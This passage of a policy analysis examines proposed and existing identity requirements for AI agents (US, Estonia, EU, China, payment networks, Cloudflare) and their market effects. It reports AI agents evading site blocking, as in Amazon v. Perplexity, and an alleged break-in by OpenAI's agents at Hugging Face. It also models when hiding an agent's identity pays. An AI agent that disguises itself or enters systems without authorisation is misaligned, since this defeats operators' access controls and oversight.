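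The bill is also unclear about agents that don't use the new interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user, which may well be how a hobbyist's agent works. The draft's registration clause covers only agents that use the interface, but the section-by-section summary says that only registered agents could access large platforms on someone's behalf. On the narrower reading, the hobbyist could keep using an unregistered agent but would have no right of access, and the platform might detect and block the agent. On the broader reading, any agent would have to be registered before someone could use it on a large platform.

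### What the bill leaves open

The draft bill doesn't require a bond. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also leaves open who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised, and under what conditions an agent can legally bind its user to a contract. The marketplace could therefore use the register to find out whom to complain about, but the register wouldn't ensure that anyone could pay. The bill would, however, create a working group of federal agencies to develop proposals for preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes.

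Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* noted that the draft's prerequisites, which include privacy and security protection in agents' dealings with platforms and consumers, were not yet in place. The draft gives the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 180 days after enactment to identify open protocols for showing an agent's identity, its registration status and its user's permission, or to publish model standards if none exist. The protocols must be free of licensing fees and patent restrictions, which would prevent a large provider from charging rivals to use them. Web Bot Auth is an obvious candidate to meet part of this requirement.

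Warner's office promises that the bill will let start-ups compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". This is fairly plausible for a start-up that sells shopping agents and today has no right to enter a marketplace that prefers its own agents. Self-hosters would benefit too if the FTC allowed self-attestation and kept platforms' security standards narrow, but the draft leaves both decisions to the FTC.

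The bill has little chance of becoming law in its present form. Warner is the only sponsor in the official record. He introduced the bill as part of a larger AI package and cited the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

### Estonia's agent code

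Estonia is closer to legislating, but its measure is much smaller. The government announced in June 2026 that it would give AI agents ID numbers. According to *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026), the purpose is to let people use an agent without handing it their entire digital identity. Estonians use that identity to bank, sign contracts and deal with the state, so an agent holding all of it could do a lot of damage.

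Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, explains that Estonia's plan extends the country's existing arrangements for letting one person act for another to software acting for a person, and gives agents no new rights or legal personhood. Some headlines overstated the plan. Euronews' *Estonia creates AI 'ID codes' to govern autonomous agents* (2026) made the codes sound as if they already existed, and Bloomberg's headline referred to legal rights for bots.

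Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarises reporting by the public broadcaster ERR, describes an Estonian plan under which a person would register an additional code for their agent. A shared register would link the code to the person, so that the authorities could check whom an agent was acting for. This is a simple form of identity binding. As reported, the plan includes no test of the agent or its model and doesn't require an AI company to vouch for the person.

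The original version would have let companies register agents and let each person have several. The government narrowed it to individuals with one agent each, and will assess how that works before going further. The hobbyist could therefore get a code, but the lamp firm could not. This is odd, because Liina Vahtras, the economy minister responsible for the bill, had presented registration as a way to close an accountability gap in business (*Before we power businesses with AI agents*, 2026).

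The limit of one agent per person could favor large providers. Somebody who uses ChatGPT to book flights and a self-hosted agent to sort bills would have to choose which gets the code. If most people chose the better-known product, services would mainly receive codes from large providers' customers and have less reason to support other agents. Allowing several codes per person would avoid this but require a larger register.

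Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the draft incomplete and contradictory, and warned that adopting it as written could be dangerous. Arne Ansper, its development manager, told ERR that registering an agent doesn't make it secure. The agent would also need a way to authenticate itself and sign documents with security comparable to that of a national ID card. If people gave broad powers to agents with weaker protection, overall security could fall.

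Ansper's objection is convincing, because anyone can copy a code that has no key behind it. But meeting it could raise costs for self-hosters. An Estonian ID card keeps its keys in a chip, and its owner enters a PIN to sign, whereas an agent that works overnight has to sign without its owner present. A large provider can keep customers' keys in specialised hardware. A hobbyist would need similar hardware at home or a company to hold the key. A free state service that held keys would probably improve access more than the code itself.

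The State Chancellery was the only government body to approve the draft by the October deadline. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act. The reports describe a code that people can register, and they mention no fee and no penalty for agents without one. The code would become mandatory in practice only if banks or public services began to require it. That could happen quickly, because Estonia has only 1.3 million people and nearly everyone already uses the same digital ID.

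### US standards and general rules in the EU and China

In February 2026, without waiting for Congress, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may do. The project focuses on agents inside businesses and draws on existing tools such as OAuth. NIST's guidance is voluntary, but it would gain influence if regulators, large customers or insurers later made it a condition of doing business.

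The European Union's AI Act requires some agents to disclose that they are AI, but not who runs them. Since August 2026, Article 50 has required makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to ensure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. If a European lamp firm built an agent that emailed a wholesaler's sales staff, the firm could count as the maker, and the agent would have to reveal that it was an AI. The duty would probably not apply if the agent placed a web order that no human read.

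Complying may take only one sentence in the email. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't extend to Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €400,000 would face a fine of at most €12,000. The rule gives a hosted agent almost no advantage over a self-hosted one.

China already identifies many deployers through its general real-name rules. Companies that provide internet access or register domains must verify their customers' identities and refuse service to anyone who won't identify themselves. A Chinese lamp firm that published a signing key on its own domain would therefore already have had its identity verified, although a foreign wholesaler couldn't necessarily look it up. Since September 2025, China has also required online services to label AI-generated content,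 both visibly and in the file's metadata. Those labels can identify the service that produced the content, but not who sent an agent to buy something.

### Payment networks

Payment companies can impose conditions much faster than legislatures. In April 2025, Mastercard announced Agent Pay, a programme that requires AI agents to register with Mastercard and pass verification before they can pay. Each agent then receives a token that replaces the card number. The token works only for that agent and within limits the cardholder has set, so it is much less useful to a thief than the card number would be.

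Visa followed in October 2025 with its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on Web Bot Auth. An agent that Visa has approved signs its messages to a shop, including whether it is there to browse or to pay, and the shop checks the signature against a key that Visa makes available. Unlike with an ordinary signature, a well-known company vouches for the key, and Visa decides which agents to vouch for. When Visa opened its wider agent programme, the partners it named included Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity. By contrast, a firm with one agent of its own might bring Visa only one purchase a day, but Visa would still have to vet it.

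Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, relies more on the buyer's permission. The buyer signs a delegation credential, which Google calls a mandate, and the shop and payment company can check it later if there is a dispute. Anyone can implement the protocol, with any model. But for the first version, Google expected participants to start with hand-picked lists of agents they trusted, so unknown firms again face the problem of getting listed.

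None of these schemes stops an agent from paying in other ways. The lamp firm may well buy from its wholesalers on monthly invoices, which the card networks' rules wouldn't affect. On the marketplace, its agent could use a stored card as a human customer would, if the marketplace allowed it. The pressure to join the networks' programmes would increase if shops began to refuse card payments from agents outside them, or if banks treated those payments as likely fraud. An easy way to join through its own bank would then help a small deployer more than free signing software.

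The table below includes Cloudflare's lists, which, like the payment networks' programmes, are conditions set by private companies. The last column shows whether each measure applies to self-hosted agents, either by imposing a duty or by offering a way to gain access.

| Status | Measure | Who identifies themselves, and to whom | If they don't | Reaches self-hosted agents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
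| In force | EU AI Act, Article 50 | The agent's maker ensures that people know it is an AI | Fine | Yes, at least in business use |
| In force | China's real-name rules | Customers, to internet and domain companies | No service | Yes, through those companies |
| Draft law | US AI AGENT Act | The agent's provider, to the FTC | Large platforms may refuse the agent | Yes; the June draft includes people who run an agent only for themselves |
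| Draft law | Estonia's agent code | An individual, to a state register | No penalty reported | Individuals' agents, one each; companies' agents not at first |
| Voluntary guidance in preparation | NIST's work on agent identity | Nobody has to | Nothing | Only if they choose to follow it |
| Private condition | Mastercard Agent Pay and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's operator, to the network | No access to the agent programme; other ways to pay may remain | Only if the network approves them |
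| Private condition | Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The buyer signs a permission; shops and payment companies choose which agents to trust | They may decline the payment | Yes technically, but they need others' trust |
| Private condition | Cloudflare's lists of signed agents and verified bots | The agent's operator, to Cloudflare | Websites may block the agent | Only if Cloudflare accepts them |

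## When does the cost of a requirement favour large firms?

A domain name costs about $15 a year whether the buyer is OpenAI or a two-person lamp firm, but OpenAI can spread that cost over far more work. The compliance cost of a single task is

```
cost per task = F/q + v
```

where F is the yearly fixed cost of compliance, q is the number of tasks the agent does in a year, and v is the extra compliance cost of each task, such as storing a record of it. F stays the same however much the agent does, so F/q falls as q rises.

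The table gives F/q for three requirements and three sizes of deployer. All the figures are illustrative.

| Yearly fixed cost | 10,000 tasks a year | 1 million tasks | 1 billion tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $15 for a domain name | $0.0015 | $0.000015 | $0.000000015 |
| $500 for a check of company documents | $0.05 | $0.0005 | $0.0000005 |
| $20,000 for an audit and certificate | $2 | $0.02 | $0.00002 |

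In every row, the smallest deployer pays 100,000 times as much per task as the largest. This hardly matters for the domain name, because $0.0015 a task is too little to make a deployer give up a useful agent. The cost of the audit, however, could be enough to make the smallest deployer do so.

The per-task cost v gives a large provider little advantage unless the provider gets a volume discount. A fee of one cent per task would cost the smallest deployer $100 a year and the largest $10 million. A regulator that had to fund a register could therefore charge by use and avoid most of the advantage to large firms.

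The lamp firm may do far fewer than 10,000 tasks a year. If an evening's stock check and orders count as one task, it does 365, and the audit costs about $55 an evening. And if a hosted agent at, say, $200 a month does the job nearly as well, the owners will stop self-hosting long before F reaches $20,000.

### When every modified model needs its own certificate

If the certificate covers a model rather than a deployment, a firm with N variants has a yearly fixed cost of N × F. Suppose the lamp firm retrains its model four times a year as its parts list changes, and also tries two other models. Six certificates at $20,000 each would cost $120,000, or $12 a task even at 10,000 tasks. A large provider also changes its models, but ten certificates spread over a billion tasks would cost it $0.0002 a task.

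Deployers of open-weight models could share some of this cost. If one certificate for the published version of Qwen covered everyone who ran it, Alibaba or a trade association could pay once on behalf of thousands of deployers. The lamp firm could switch between two certified models without paying for a new certificate. But the shared certificate would not cover a retrained model, as under an attestation rule, so deployers would have a reason to run popular models as published.

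Many businesses might not mind the requirement, since few of the AI developers in the Menlo survey retrain models. The cost would fall on the minority that adapt a model to unusual work. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act registers providers rather than models, so under it each provider would need only one registration, however many models it retrained.

### How a provider can gain from a rule that costs it money

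A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) sets out this idea and notes that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The dominant firm can gain even if its rivals stay in business, because they sell less when their costs rise, and it can then charge more or sell more straight away. If it cut prices to drive them out, it would have to lose money first.

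Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of competitors, each too small to affect the market price. The dominant firm serves the customers that the fringe leaves. It gains from a rule if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its own average cost. The model implies that this price rise is

```
price rise = M / (1 + D / (S × (1 − k)))
```

where M is the increase in what it costs the small firms to do one more task, D is the percentage by which total demand falls when the price rises by 1%, S is the percentage by which the small firms' supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and k is the dominant firm's market share.

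If M is one cent, D is 1 and S is 2, a dominant firm with a 70% market share could raise its price by about 0.38 cents a task without losing sales. The $20,000 audit would cost it only 0.002 cents a task. With a 98% share, it could raise its price by just 0.04 cents, because competitors that small were barely holding the price down before the rule. A large provider would therefore earn very little from a rule that burdened only firms like the lamp maker, but it could earn a lot from one that made open-weight models more expensive for everyone, including AT&T.

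A yearly audit doesn't quite fit this model, because it doesn't raise the cost of an additional task. It is a fixed cost, and fixed costs reduce competition mainly by driving some firms out and discouraging others from entering. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can gain from this even if its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more.

Suppose three similar companies sell hosted agents. Each earns $9 million a year before fixed costs of $8 million, which leaves a profit of $1 million. A new rule then adds $1 million to each company's fixed costs, and one company, which now only breaks even, closes. The other two have less competition and more customers. In a standard model where firms choose how much to sell, each now earns $16 million before fixed costs. Each makes a profit of $7 million, although the rule raised its costs by as much as those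 of the company that closed.

The result depends on the firm being confident that a rival will leave first. A provider with a famous product and plenty of other income has good reason to be confident. The companies at risk would be medium-sized competitors, such as a start-up that hosts open-weight agents for other businesses. The lamp firm is more a potential customer than a competitor, though its ability to run its own agent puts some limit on what providers can charge.

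Firms have tried to use regulation this way before. Hviid and Olczak cite research on American makers of brand-name drugs, which lobbied in the 1970s for rules that disadvantaged generic producers. Open-weight models, like generics, are cheaper substitutes for well-known products. But a rule can favour large firms even if no provider lobbied for it, so knowing providers' motives wouldn't be enough to tell whether an identity requirement is harmful.

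Higher prices alone wouldn't show that an identity requirement harms customers. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that if a rule also increases demand, customers may be better off despite paying more. An identity requirement could increase demand for agents if it persuaded many more shops to accept them.

### Renting a large company's identity

A deployer that can't afford $20,000 may be able to use a hosting company's identity. The company would get one certificate, sign its customers' requests with it and charge each customer a small fee. Browserbase and Amazon's AgentCore already sign traffic for their customers, though this doesn't yet require an expensive certificate.

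In the example, a deployer with 10,000 tasks would pay up to $2 a task for this service, because its own certificate would cost that much. The fee could settle anywhere between $2 and the host's extra cost, which is close to zero apart from the risk that a customer's bad behaviour damages the host's reputation. If a dozen hosts compete, the fee should fall to a few cents or less, removing most of the large firms' cost advantage. If websites accept only two or three hosts, it could stay much nearer $2.

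The bigger danger for open-weight models is that the host might sign only for agents that run on its own models. A large AI provider would have an obvious reason to do this. The lamp firm would then have to give up Qwen to get an identity, so a requirement to identify who runs an agent would in effect restrict which model it uses. A host that makes its money from servers or browsers has less reason to care which model its customers choose. Renting from such a host would strengthen cloud companies rather than AI providers, except where they are the same company.

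Renting also has drawbacks beyond the fee. The host can see some of the firm's traffic, raise the fee later, or cut the firm off. If the firm leaves, it may lose any good record it has built under the host's key.

### Evidence from the EU's data protection law

No one has yet measured how an identity requirement affects the market for agents. The best-studied comparison is probably the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires firms of every size to document how they use personal data, have a legal basis, such as consent, for using it, and respond to people's requests about it. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

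Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing each time as a visitor from France. One week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the average site had cut its vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep large vendors, and market concentration rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on a standard index that adds up the squares of all vendors' percentage market shares.

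Google and Facebook account for that whole increase. Without them, the index fell by 6%. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one of the two, they kept Google's in 98.9% of cases. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites another study that also found that large technology companies gained share in advertising and analytics.

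The formula F/q + v explains only part of this. The vendors' own compliance costs may have mattered, but the index rose within a week because websites chose which vendors to keep. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have preferred large vendors because those vendors offered a better product or seemed less of a legal risk. A wholesaler could choose which agents to admit for the same reasons. If a law held wholesalers responsible for harm by agents they let in, they might admit ChatGPT Agent and turn away the lamp firm's agent, even if the firm had bought every available certificate.

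By the end of 2018 the overall index was back at its starting level, though advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no group of unaffected websites for comparison, so they put most weight on the first week, when other causes had little time to act. The later recovery is harder to interpret because vendor use had already been growing for years, and websites may have relaxed when they saw that regulators weren't issuing fines. The first fines in this industry came at the end of 2020.

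Weak enforcement can help small firms. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found no sign that the law had changed the distribution of trackers in mobile apps, and suggested that some small tracking companies might gain an advantage by attracting less attention from regulators. A hobbyist who ignored a registration law might benefit similarly. But websites would enforce a de facto mandate with traffic filters that check everyone automatically, so small deployers couldn't escape it by being too minor to pursue. Any increase in concentration might therefore last longer than it did under the GDPR.

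#### Apps that closed and apps that never opened

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines how the GDPR affected the supply of new apps, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. In the paper's model, a developer creates an app if its expected revenue exceeds a fixed development cost. The GDPR raises that cost and may also reduce revenue. Developers know what their existing apps earn, so they withdraw the weakest ones. They have to guess what a new app will earn, so a higher cost also stops some apps that would have done well.

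About a third of the apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, but they accounted for only 3.3% of usage. More worryingly, the number of new apps fell by 47%, and the number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%. If developers had been able to predict which apps would succeed, the missing apps would have been mostly failures.

The figure for exits is probably too high. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) points out that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps out of its store at the same time. The number of apps fell by more than 116,000 on a single day in March, well before the GDPR took effect, and Apple's store saw no comparable drop. In Janßen and colleagues' own comparison between countries, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the year after the law took effect, but so did between 38% and 50% of apps from developers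 in six other countries, including India and Japan. Unless the GDPR affected developers outside Europe about as strongly as those in the EU, something else removed many of the apps. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review by Martin and von Grafenstein, concludes that the criticism casts serious doubt on the study.

The finding on entry is somewhat stronger, because the number of new apps also roughly halved in Apple's store, which Google's clear-out didn't affect. Entry had started to fall in both stores before the law took effect, though. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers preparing for the law, but a maturing market could also explain it. Their survey of 650 German app developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

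Studies of investment reach a similar conclusion, and they do have a comparison group. Martin and von Grafenstein report that the monthly number of venture capital deals in the EU fell by roughly 22–25% relative to the United States after the law took effect, with larger effects on younger companies. They say these figures need confirmation.

#### How far the comparison with agents goes

The GDPR restricts the use of personal data, which online advertising relies on, so studies of the GDPR combine the cost of paperwork with the cost of losing data. Only the paperwork cost has a counterpart in an identity requirement, which would leave the lamp firm's agent free to do the same work as before.

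Much of the GDPR's burden also comes from not knowing what the law requires. Martin and von Grafenstein cite surveys in which about 80% of German companies call legal uncertainty a key challenge, and nearly 80% had not fully implemented the law after six years. A simple signing rule should create little of this uncertainty, because a cryptographic signature is either valid or not, but a duty to have "reasonable" security could create much more, and a large provider has lawyers to interpret it.

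An identity rule could be harsher than the GDPR in one respect. A small firm that was slow to comply with the GDPR could usually keep trading, but an agent without an accepted identity might lose access the same day.

The GDPR also created a new industry of companies that help others comply. In Johnson and colleagues' data, websites' use of privacy-compliance vendors more than doubled by the end of 2018. Martin and von Grafenstein trace a substantial software sector, most of it American, to the law. If something similar happened with agent identity, specialists would lower F for small deployers, but this would take time and some of them might give up first.

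The evidence makes it plausible that a costly identity requirement would discourage new agent companies, and that wary website operators would favour well-known companies. It doesn't provide a usable estimate of the size of either effect.

### When identity helps an unknown deployer

The argument so far covers only the cost of identity. A credential may also benefit the lamp firm more than OpenAI, which already has a reputation. A wholesaler that can't tell honest strangers from dishonest ones may sensibly refuse them all, including the lamp firm.

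Suppose the wholesaler makes $15 on an honest order and loses $400 on a fraudulent one. If 5% of orders from unknown agents are fraudulent, every hundred orders bring in $1,425 and lose $2,000, so the wholesaler is better off blocking them. Suppose it can instead ask for a credential, and only 1% of orders from unknown agents that have one are fraudulent. A hundred of these orders bring in $1,485 and lose $400. The wholesaler should accept them, and the lamp firm gets a customer account it couldn't get before. OpenAI gains much less, because the wholesaler was probably willing to accept its agents anyway.

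Experiments with online shops support this. Many shops display a seal showing that an outside company has checked their security or business practices. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized experiment in which showing a seal made shoppers more likely to complete a purchase. *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) analyses randomized experiments covering more than 250,000 transactions at 493 retailers. Seals helped small retailers more than large ones, and worked better on new shoppers than on experienced ones. A seal partly made up for the reputation a shop gets from high sales and the confidence a shopper gets from having bought before. Seals also did more for expensive baskets late in a purchase, when the shopper had more to lose.

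This is fairly good evidence that a credential can narrow the gap between an unknown firm and a famous one. However, a large seal provider ran the experiments and supplied the data, and it had an interest in showing that seals work. Randomization makes the comparison between shops with and without a seal fair, but the company could still choose which experiments to share. The seals were also voluntary. If every agent had to carry a credential, having one wouldn't make the lamp firm stand out. The firm would benefit only if the requirement kept out enough fraudsters to make wholesalers less suspicious of strangers.

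Shoppers may also have trusted the seals more than they should have. Edelman's findings on TRUSTe's seal suggest that dishonest sites were especially keen to get one. A wholesaler can track its losses, so it would eventually notice if credentialed agents were no safer than others. The credential would then stop helping the lamp firm, although the firm might still have to pay for it.

### Which effect is stronger

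Let g be the average value per task of the extra access that a credential brings. A small deployer gains from the requirement if g is greater than its average cost per task, F/q + v. With 10,000 tasks and v = 0, the deployer gains from the $15 domain if it adds more than $0.0015 a task, and from the $20,000 audit if it adds more than $2 a task. For a large provider that already has access nearly everywhere, both g and the average cost per task are close to zero.

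These conditions decide which way a particular requirement tips the market:

| | Favours large providers | Favours unknown deployers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed cost | High compared with the value of a small deployer's tasks | Low enough for a few hundred tasks to cover |
| What needs approval | Every variant of the model | The deployer, once |
| Why services refuse unknown agents | They want no outside agents, or only famous ones | They fear fraud and can't tell who is honest |
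| Who can issue an identity | A few companies that tie it to their own models | Many competing issuers, whose credentials services accept equally |
| Cost to a fraudster | About the same as to an honest deployer | Much higher than to an honest deployer |

The first and last conditions are in tension. A fraudster can buy a domain name as cheaply as the lamp firm can, so a wholesaler learns very little about a stranger from one. The wholesaler would learn more from an audit, but an audit may cost the lamp firm more than the agent is worth. A compulsory bond would have the same problem if insurers charged a high minimum premium. Exempting small deployers would remove the cost, but an exempt firm would have no credential to show a suspicious wholesaler.

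The most promising credentials reuse a check that somebody has already paid for. For example, the lamp firm's bank could confirm the owners' identity to a wholesaler at very little cost. A fraudster who wanted a new identity every week would have to pass a bank's checks each time.

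## Does identifying itself get an independent agent admitted or blocked?

A wholesaler that can recognise the lamp firm's agent can offer it an account on good terms, but can also refuse it, slow it down or charge it more than a human customer. Identification makes all of these easier, so the firm could end up worse off even if the credential is free.

A credential can reassure a site operator who is worried about fraud. But an operator who earns money from advertising, or from their own shopping agent, may not want outside agents at all, and identification on each request just makes those agents easier to detect.

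Amazon's robots.txt file shows how a name can count against an agent. A site uses this file to ask automated visitors to keep out of some or all of its pages, and it can address bots by name. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Amazon added restrictions on bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2025. Meta's Muse assistant, launched in September 2026, had no bot name that Amazon could put in the file (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*). Amazon relied on its customer terms instead, and still blocked Muse that month.

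### When hiding pays

Let V be the value of a visit to the deployer, a the chance that the site admits an agent that identifies itself, d the chance that the site detects one that doesn't, and L the deployer's loss if the site catches it, such as a closed account. Identifying is worth aV on average, and hiding is worth (1 − d)V − dL. Identifying therefore pays better when

```
a > 1 − d − d × L/V
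```

The table takes V as $10 and d as 20%. All the figures are illustrative.

| Deployer | Loss if caught | Average value of hiding | Identifying pays better if the chance of admission is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fraudster with disposable accounts | $0 | $8 | 80% |
| Lamp firm | $20 | $4 | 40% |
| Large provider | $100 | −$12 | 0% |

If the site blocks every agent that identifies itself, the large provider stays away, the lamp firm has a reason to hide, and the fraudster hides as before. Because the block drives off the agents with the most to lose, the site's unidentified traffic becomes more dangerous on average, which seems to justify the operator's suspicion.

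If better detection let the site catch half of all hidden agents, hiding would cost the lamp firm an average of $5 a visit, so the firm would stop hiding. But it still wouldn't get in, and hiding would still be worth $5 to the fraudster.

Many people would refuse to disguise their agent even if doing so benefited them, and some agents may resemble ordinary browsers only because their makers built them on one. But developers do respond to blocking. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) describes an arms race in which a way around each new defence soon appears.

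A site could try to end the race by promising to admit honest agents. Agents have little reason to trust that promise if the site can break it once they have identified themselves. The fair-access duty in the AI AGENT Act would make such a promise binding on the largest platforms.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known legal dispute over a hidden shopping agent concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for its next step.

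About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop sending agents to buy from its store. Perplexity agreed, then started again, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the store, and repeated this afterwards.

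The dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string announcing that the user had switched on an agent, which would have allowed Amazon to block the Assistant. Amazon still identified and blocked it at first, and the two companies disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly altered the string. If it did, the case is a clear example of a developer hiding its agent because a site had refused it.

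#### The demand and the reply

On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a formal demand to stop entering Amazon's websites covertly, accusing it of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). In a public statement, Amazon argued that outside shopping apps should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon was therefore asking Perplexity both to accept a refusal and to identify its agent, which would have made the refusal easy to enforce.

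Perplexity called the demand bullying. It said Amazon should welcome easier shopping but cared more about showing people adverts and sponsored results (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). It also said Comet kept customers' Amazon passwords on their own devices.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon argued in its complaint that trespass by code was as unlawful as trespass with a lockpick. It also accused Comet of degrading its customers' shopping experience, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity later told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools, according to Atkins's *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (2026). Those tools included Rufus, a shopping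 chatbot, and a feature that buys from other companies' websites.

#### The injunction and the appeal

Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, having indicated earlier that it was a close call. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), she found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after the formal demand and had sent private user data to its own servers. The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and told the company to destroy the Amazon data they had obtained. On this view, an agent needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

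Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold before it took effect. The court threw out the injunction on 4 August.

The court's reasoning depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges treated the Assistant as a tool, not a person. Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the browser on the customer's computer and never contacted Amazon's servers directly. The judges concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity.

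Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the court considered this harm too abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The court added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology.

The judges limited the decision to the facts before them, left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service.

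Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. As of that filing, the latest reported step, the case is with the lower court and Comet is not under any injunction.

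#### What the ruling means for people who run their own agents

The ruling may do more for AI developers than for people like the lamp firm's owners. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says it may give developers some protection. Perplexity won because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. The lamp firm is both customer and deployer, so it can't use that defence. It would have to argue that an account holder already has permission to use the site and may do so with any tool it likes. The court didn't decide this, though its concern about criminalising ordinary customers suggests some sympathy for the argument.

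Contract law is the more immediate problem for the firm. Customers agree to Amazon's Conditions of Use when they shop there, and Amazon told Muse's users that continued access by an unauthorised agent would violate those conditions. Amazon could probably close the lamp firm's account without going to court. Perplexity could afford to fight for a year, but a firm with two owners would almost certainly switch the agent off.

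Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to capture and store customers' passwords, although Meta had said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them. If the lamp firm hosts its own agent and keeps its password on its own server, no outside AI company stores the password. A signature would deal with the complaint about identification. Neither measure would help if Amazon didn't want outside agents at all.

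Amazon's policy doesn't obviously favour large AI providers. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon would be the first to benefit, because its own agents would face less competition. But large providers can bargain for access. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners for outside agents. If those talks led to deals with a few providers, a customer who wanted an agent on Amazon would have to choose one of theirs. The lamp firm could sign every request correctly and still be blocked because it had no deal.

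### Is Cloudflare a gatekeeper?

Amazon can build its own defences, but most wholesalers buy theirs, and the supplier then influences which agents get through. Critics of Cloudflare's signed-agent list object that agents would need one company's approval to use much of the web. Cloudflare writes the policy, reviews applications and can remove members. In August 2025, it accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers and removed the company from its list of verified bots. Perplexity could withstand this, and a year later its Comet browser had the largest share of the agent traffic that HUMAN Security recognised. A small deployer removed from the list might not learn why its orders were failing.

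Cloudflare replies that each website decides which agents to admit and that anyone may publish a registry of agents. Website owners do have the final say, but few will investigate individual agents or add a rival registry when Cloudflare's list is already included in their traffic filter. Cloudflare's argument would be much stronger if its customers could add an outside registry as easily as they can switch on Cloudflare's list.

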